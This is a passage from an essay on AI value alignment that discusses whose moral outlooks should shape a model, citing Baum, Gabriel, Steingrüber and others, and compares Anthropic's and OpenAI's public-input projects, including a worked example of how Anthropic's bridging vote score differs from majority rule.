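Animals such as cows can suffer but make no moral judgments, so a distribution of moral outlooks leaves them out. In Baum's example, robots that manage livestock and learn only from farmers and consumers could continue present cruelty or make it worse, because they may lack the sympathy that some farmhands feel. Observing the animals' behavior would help, but people would still have to guess what it means.

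It makes more sense to treat future people and animals as beings whose interests matter than as voters whose votes are missing. Gabriel sees an advantage in aligning AI with moral principles because they can cover animals, the natural world and people not yet born. A developer can write such a principle into the model's rules and check that the persona set includes people who care about these interests and can argue for them.

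The living population is also partly a product of past wrongs. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a summary of a later paper by Seth Baum, warns that if society's combined values control AI, people could try to manipulate the combination, even by changing who makes up society through fertility policy or genocide. A strictly proportional target would reward such manipulation, because a murdered minority would no longer be counted in the population. A minimum share for each outlook would at least keep a small surviving group represented.

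### Who should choose

Steingrüber and Baum divide the answers into "epistocratic" ones, which leave the choice to moral experts, and "democratic" ones, which give it to the people affected. Training methods are compatible with both, because preference data can come from philosophers or from the public, and personas can represent either group.

According to MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue in a paper that crowdsourcing, human feedback and written constitutions all fall short on disputed moral questions, because they provide neither good enough evidence nor political legitimacy. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are ways of putting values into a model, not ways of deciding which values to put in. They are right, but developers who have only these techniques still lack a justification for the values they put in.

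A few companies have consulted the public directly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) mentions efforts to draw principles from representative samples or from the communities that AI affects most. Two of the best-known company projects consulted different populations.

| | Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | OpenAI's collective alignment work (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,000 US adults, selected to be representative | Just over 1,000 people from 19 countries |
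| Task | Propose rules for a chatbot and vote on other people's | Rank possible answers to sensitive prompts and give reasons |
| Result | A public constitution, used to train an experimental model | Changes to the company's published rules for its models |
| Final decision | Anthropic and its partner, the Collective Intelligence Project | OpenAI |

Anthropic's sample resembles the national-census target, while OpenAI's partly resembles the world target. But OpenAI's sample averaged about 50 people per country, too few to represent the disagreements within any one country well. Neither company tried to give each viewpoint an equal number of participants.

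Anthropic's project also departed from simple head counts when it combined the votes. It used software that sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and favored statements with support in both. The score multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose one group has 80% of the participants and the other 20%:

| | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | All participants | Score |
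|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Statement 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

Statement 1 is more popular overall, but statement 2 wins. This is closer to Gabriel's overlapping consensus than to majority rule, and it can leave disagreements unresolved. Participants proposed both putting the common good before individual liberty and the reverse. Neither proposal got enough support across the groups, so the public constitution didn't settle the question. Steingrüber and Baum fear that democratic methods will often yield only a "lowest common denominator", and that somebody else will have to decide the rest.

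OpenAI kept more of the decision for itself. It adopted some of the changes that participants' answers suggested but held back others, including looser rules on political content tailored to individuals. It may have had good reasons, since such content could help manipulate elections. But a company's rules don't gain the legitimacy of a vote when participants can only advise.

Neither company seems to have published a successor in 2026 that gives the public more control, although a smaller project could easily have gone unnoticed. Anthropic's interviews with 81,000 Claude users reached far more people but didn't ask them to choose Claude's rules.

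None of these projects asked people the question behind the four targets, which is whether a model should weight views by how many people hold them, treat them equally, or do something in between. Asking it would run into what Steingrüber and Baum call the bootstrapping problem, because the developer has to choose whom to ask before anyone can vote on who counts. A practical response is to put the question separately to samples of the world's adults, the product's users, and people who don't use the product but are affected by its advice. If all three samples prefer the same rule, it matters less which of them had the right to decide. If they disagree, the developer at least knows who would have reason to object.

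Steingrüber and Baum suggest that experts might add reasons the public has missed or veto particular reasons. For persona data, experts could check that the list of viewpoints is complete and that no persona relies on factual errors. Their moral expertise gives them a weaker claim to set each viewpoint's share, since they disagree about the same questions as everyone else.
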